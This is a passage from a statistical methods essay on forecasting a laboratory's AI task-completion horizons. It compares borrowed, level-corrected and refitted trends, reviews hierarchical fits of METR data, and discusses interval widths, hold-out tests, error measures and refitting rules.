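The next table compares four ways to forecast the laboratory's horizon in the invented example. "Local-only" means assuming that future models will match the latest local one. The table gives typical errors in doublings, excluding the future model's own random variation.

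| Version | Borrowed | Estimated locally | Error at month 6 | Error at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | Form, slope and level | Nothing | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Level-corrected | Form, slope and part of the level | Part of the level | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Fully refitted | Form | Slope and level | 0.91 | 3.58 |
| Local-only | Nothing | Latest result | 1.00 | 3.22 |

At month 6, the fully refitted line is slightly more accurate than the borrowed one. A year later, it is typically wrong by a factor of 12, which is worse than assuming no progress, while the level-corrected forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.9. These figures depend on the invented spreads. A full refit would do better if there were many local models or if slopes varied greatly between families.

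### Published fits that share information

The clearest measured gain from sharing is in estimating the steepness of METR's success curves. METR originally used a penalty that pulled each model's steepness towards zero. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calls the penalty a mistake and reports that removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Alexander Barry then tried pulling each steepness towards the average instead. Predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as he strengthened the pull, and were best when every model had the same steepness. The real differences between models therefore seem to be small compared with the noise in each estimate, so w in the formula should be close to zero. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that a shared steepness works better than separate ones.

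Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates individual values together with the spread within and between groups. Each task's difficulty is the value expected for its length, plus a deviation shared by its task family and one specific to the task. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs. It performed better than the shared-steepness version on all 12 of their measures, but so did their simpler model with a flexible curve and no such deviations. Most of the gain may therefore come from the curve. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

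Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used Bayesian methods to fit the tasks' difficulties and the trend in ability together. The estimated doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's own estimate from separate fits. Four trend shapes fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Steady exponential growth reached a one-month horizon around September 2028, an accelerating curve reached it around November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it.

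Hierarchical fits can also give different results. Moss found that the published horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the results differed because Moss had treated guesses of how long some tasks take humans as if they were measurements.

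For benchmark scores, Cai and colleagues estimate each family's constants with partial pooling, and nearly all of their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual scores. Pooling may also help when local data cover only some skills, because they found a correlation of more than 0.5 between families' constants for mathematics and for logical reasoning. With a correlation of exactly 0.5, a family one standard deviation above average at reasoning would be expected to be half a standard deviation above average at mathematics. But knowing the family's reasoning ability would reduce the uncertainty about its mathematics by only 13%, so reasoning data are a poor substitute for a mathematics test.

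Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, share information between questions by estimating an ability for each model checkpoint and characteristics for each question. For their 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions, this requires tens of thousands of numbers, compared with about 249 million if each checkpoint's chance of success on each question were estimated separately. They found that the abilities also helped to forecast scores on other benchmarks that measure the same thing, which could make a short local test more useful.

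Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, predict the whole training curve of a model before it is trained. Their largest dataset has 30 curves from small language models with five widths and six depths. Their hierarchical method assumes that models of the same width have related curves, and it can select whichever model would reduce uncertainty most if trained next. They report better predictions than several other methods, but one of these was also hierarchical, so pooling information across curves doesn't explain all of the improvement. All 30 models have the same basic design, so predicting one from the others is much easier than predicting another laboratory's model.

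### Widening the interval

An interval for a future model has to include uncertainty about the local level, uncertainty about the local slope and the variation of individual models around their trend. In the invented example, a model released at month 18 is 15 months from the middle of the local data. The variances are 0.25 for the level, (0.05 × 15)² = 0.56 for the slope and 1 for the individual model. They add up to 1.81, which gives a standard deviation of 1.35 doublings. An 80% interval therefore extends 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.3, on either side of the forecast. If the pooled trend predicts 80 hours for that date, the local forecast is 28 hours, with an interval from about 9 to 94 hours.

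Uncertainty about the pooled slope adds little to this, since Moss's interval for the doubling time corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3 doublings over 15 months. Uncertainty about the shape of the trend can matter more over longer periods, and the best way to show it is to give a forecast for each plausible shape.

Forecasts based on very few runs need an additional correction, because the forecaster has to estimate the noise from the same runs. Chen and colleagues use Student's t distribution, which allows for this. With five runs and three fitted constants, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 when the noise is known. Their interval describes uncertainty in the underlying curve, so anyone predicting a single run's measured result has to add that run's noise.

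If the forecast is about real work, the interval should also allow for errors in the test. METR regards the choice of tasks as its largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR removed the publicly available tasks. Fitting other reasonable success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Some of these errors cancel when forecasters compare models on the same tasks, but not when they use the horizon to predict performance in an office.

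### Choosing what to leave out

The right hold-out test depends on how someone will use the forecast:

| Left out of the fit | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Random models or tasks | Does the curve predict new results from sources it already includes? |
| A model family | Does it work for a new family from a laboratory already in the data? |
| All of a laboratory's models | Does it work for a new laboratory? |
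| A domain | Does it work for a new kind of task? |
| Everything after a certain date | Does it still work later? |

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps these questions separate by testing a learned predictor of benchmark results on new random seeds, training text, model families and tasks, with a different set of runs for each. To test new text, for example, it excludes every model trained on the C4 collection from the fitting data. The predictor did significantly better than the other scaling laws on new seeds, text and architectures.

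The "family" in METR's "leave-one-family-out" test is a group of related tasks, not models. The test removes one such group for one AI model at a time, so it measures how well the curve predicts that model's results on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence for gains from a shared steepness comes from this test and a similar one by Nguyen and Fithian, and neither measures how well the method works for a new laboratory.

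To test the correction itself, the forecaster has to imitate its intended use. For each laboratory in the data:

1. Remove all its models, including tuned versions and models that others built from them.
2. Estimate the pooled trend and the spreads from the other laboratories' models, using only those released before the forecast date.
3. Put back the laboratory's first three models and make all four versions of the forecast.
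4. Compare the forecasts with its later models.

If correcting the level of the borrowed forecast doesn't make it more accurate, either the laboratories differ too little for the correction to matter or the local measurements are too noisy. If the fully refitted forecast is the most accurate, the laboratories' slopes probably differ. With only five or six laboratories, one unusual laboratory could determine the result, even if each has released many models.

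### Scoring the forecasts

The choice of error measure can also change which version scores best. Sarcia', Basili and Cantone (2009) warn in *Using Uncertainty as a Model Selection and Comparison Criterion* that accuracy rankings of cost models depend on the test sample, the error measure and the summary statistic.

Relative error favours forecasts that are too low. Suppose a new model's horizon is equally likely to be one, two or four hours:

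| Forecast | Average relative error | Average error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42% | 1.00 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.67 |
| 4 hours | 133% | 1.00 |

The forecast of one hour has the lowest relative error, even though it is the lowest possible outcome, because relative error divides each miss by the actual value. The same miss therefore counts for less when the model turns out to be strong. If the outcomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one doubling, the forecast with the lowest expected relative error is 38% below the median. A forecast that is too low is a problem for someone judging a safety risk because it understates what the model can do.

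Log error, the absolute number of doublings between forecast and outcome, avoids this bias. Its average is lowest when the forecaster gives the median. Log error also shows how much of the error a level correction could remove, because that part has the same sign and size in every case.

Nguyen and Fithian score predictions of success on individual tasks with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% has a worse one of 0.25. Their score for an 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. The expected penalties are equal where the success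 rate is 80%.

The forecaster should also check how often the intervals contain the outcome. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals, but ten test cases are too few to judge this precisely. Even correctly calibrated intervals would contain all ten outcomes about 11% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. Needlessly wide intervals can also do well on this check, so it makes sense to compare widths too.

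Past errors can help set the intervals. Sarcia' and colleagues take the range of a cost model's earlier relative errors, defined as (actual − estimate) / actual, and solve for the actual value. If the errors ranged from −0.9 to 0.1, an estimate of three person-months becomes an interval from 3/1.9 to 3/0.9, or 1.6 to 3.3. They give more weight to projects similar to the new one, since a model that is accurate for small projects may be poor for large ones. An AI forecaster can do the same with the log errors of forecasts made equally far ahead for similar models.

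### When to refit

The spreads in the example suggest refitting within about ten months of the middle of the local data, even if nothing seems to have changed. The corrected level has a typical error of half a doubling, and error in the slope adds another 0.05 doublings a month. After ten months the slope contributes as much error as the level, and from then on it contributes more.

The forecaster should refit earlier if the task suite or scaffold changes, if the laboratory makes a major change to its training data or methods, or if its compute starts growing at a different rate. After a change of suite or scaffold, the forecaster has to repeat the comparison with older models before using any new results.

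Forecast errors can also trigger a refit. If the 80% intervals are right, one outcome in ten should fall above them and one in ten below. The results for two consecutive models should fall outside on the same side only about 2% of the time if the forecast errors are independent, and somewhat more often in practice because both forecasts use the same level correction. Two such misses are a good reason to refit, starting with the level. The forecaster should write down the rule in advance and keep the old forecasts, because accuracy can't be measured if forecasts are replaced whenever they look wrong.
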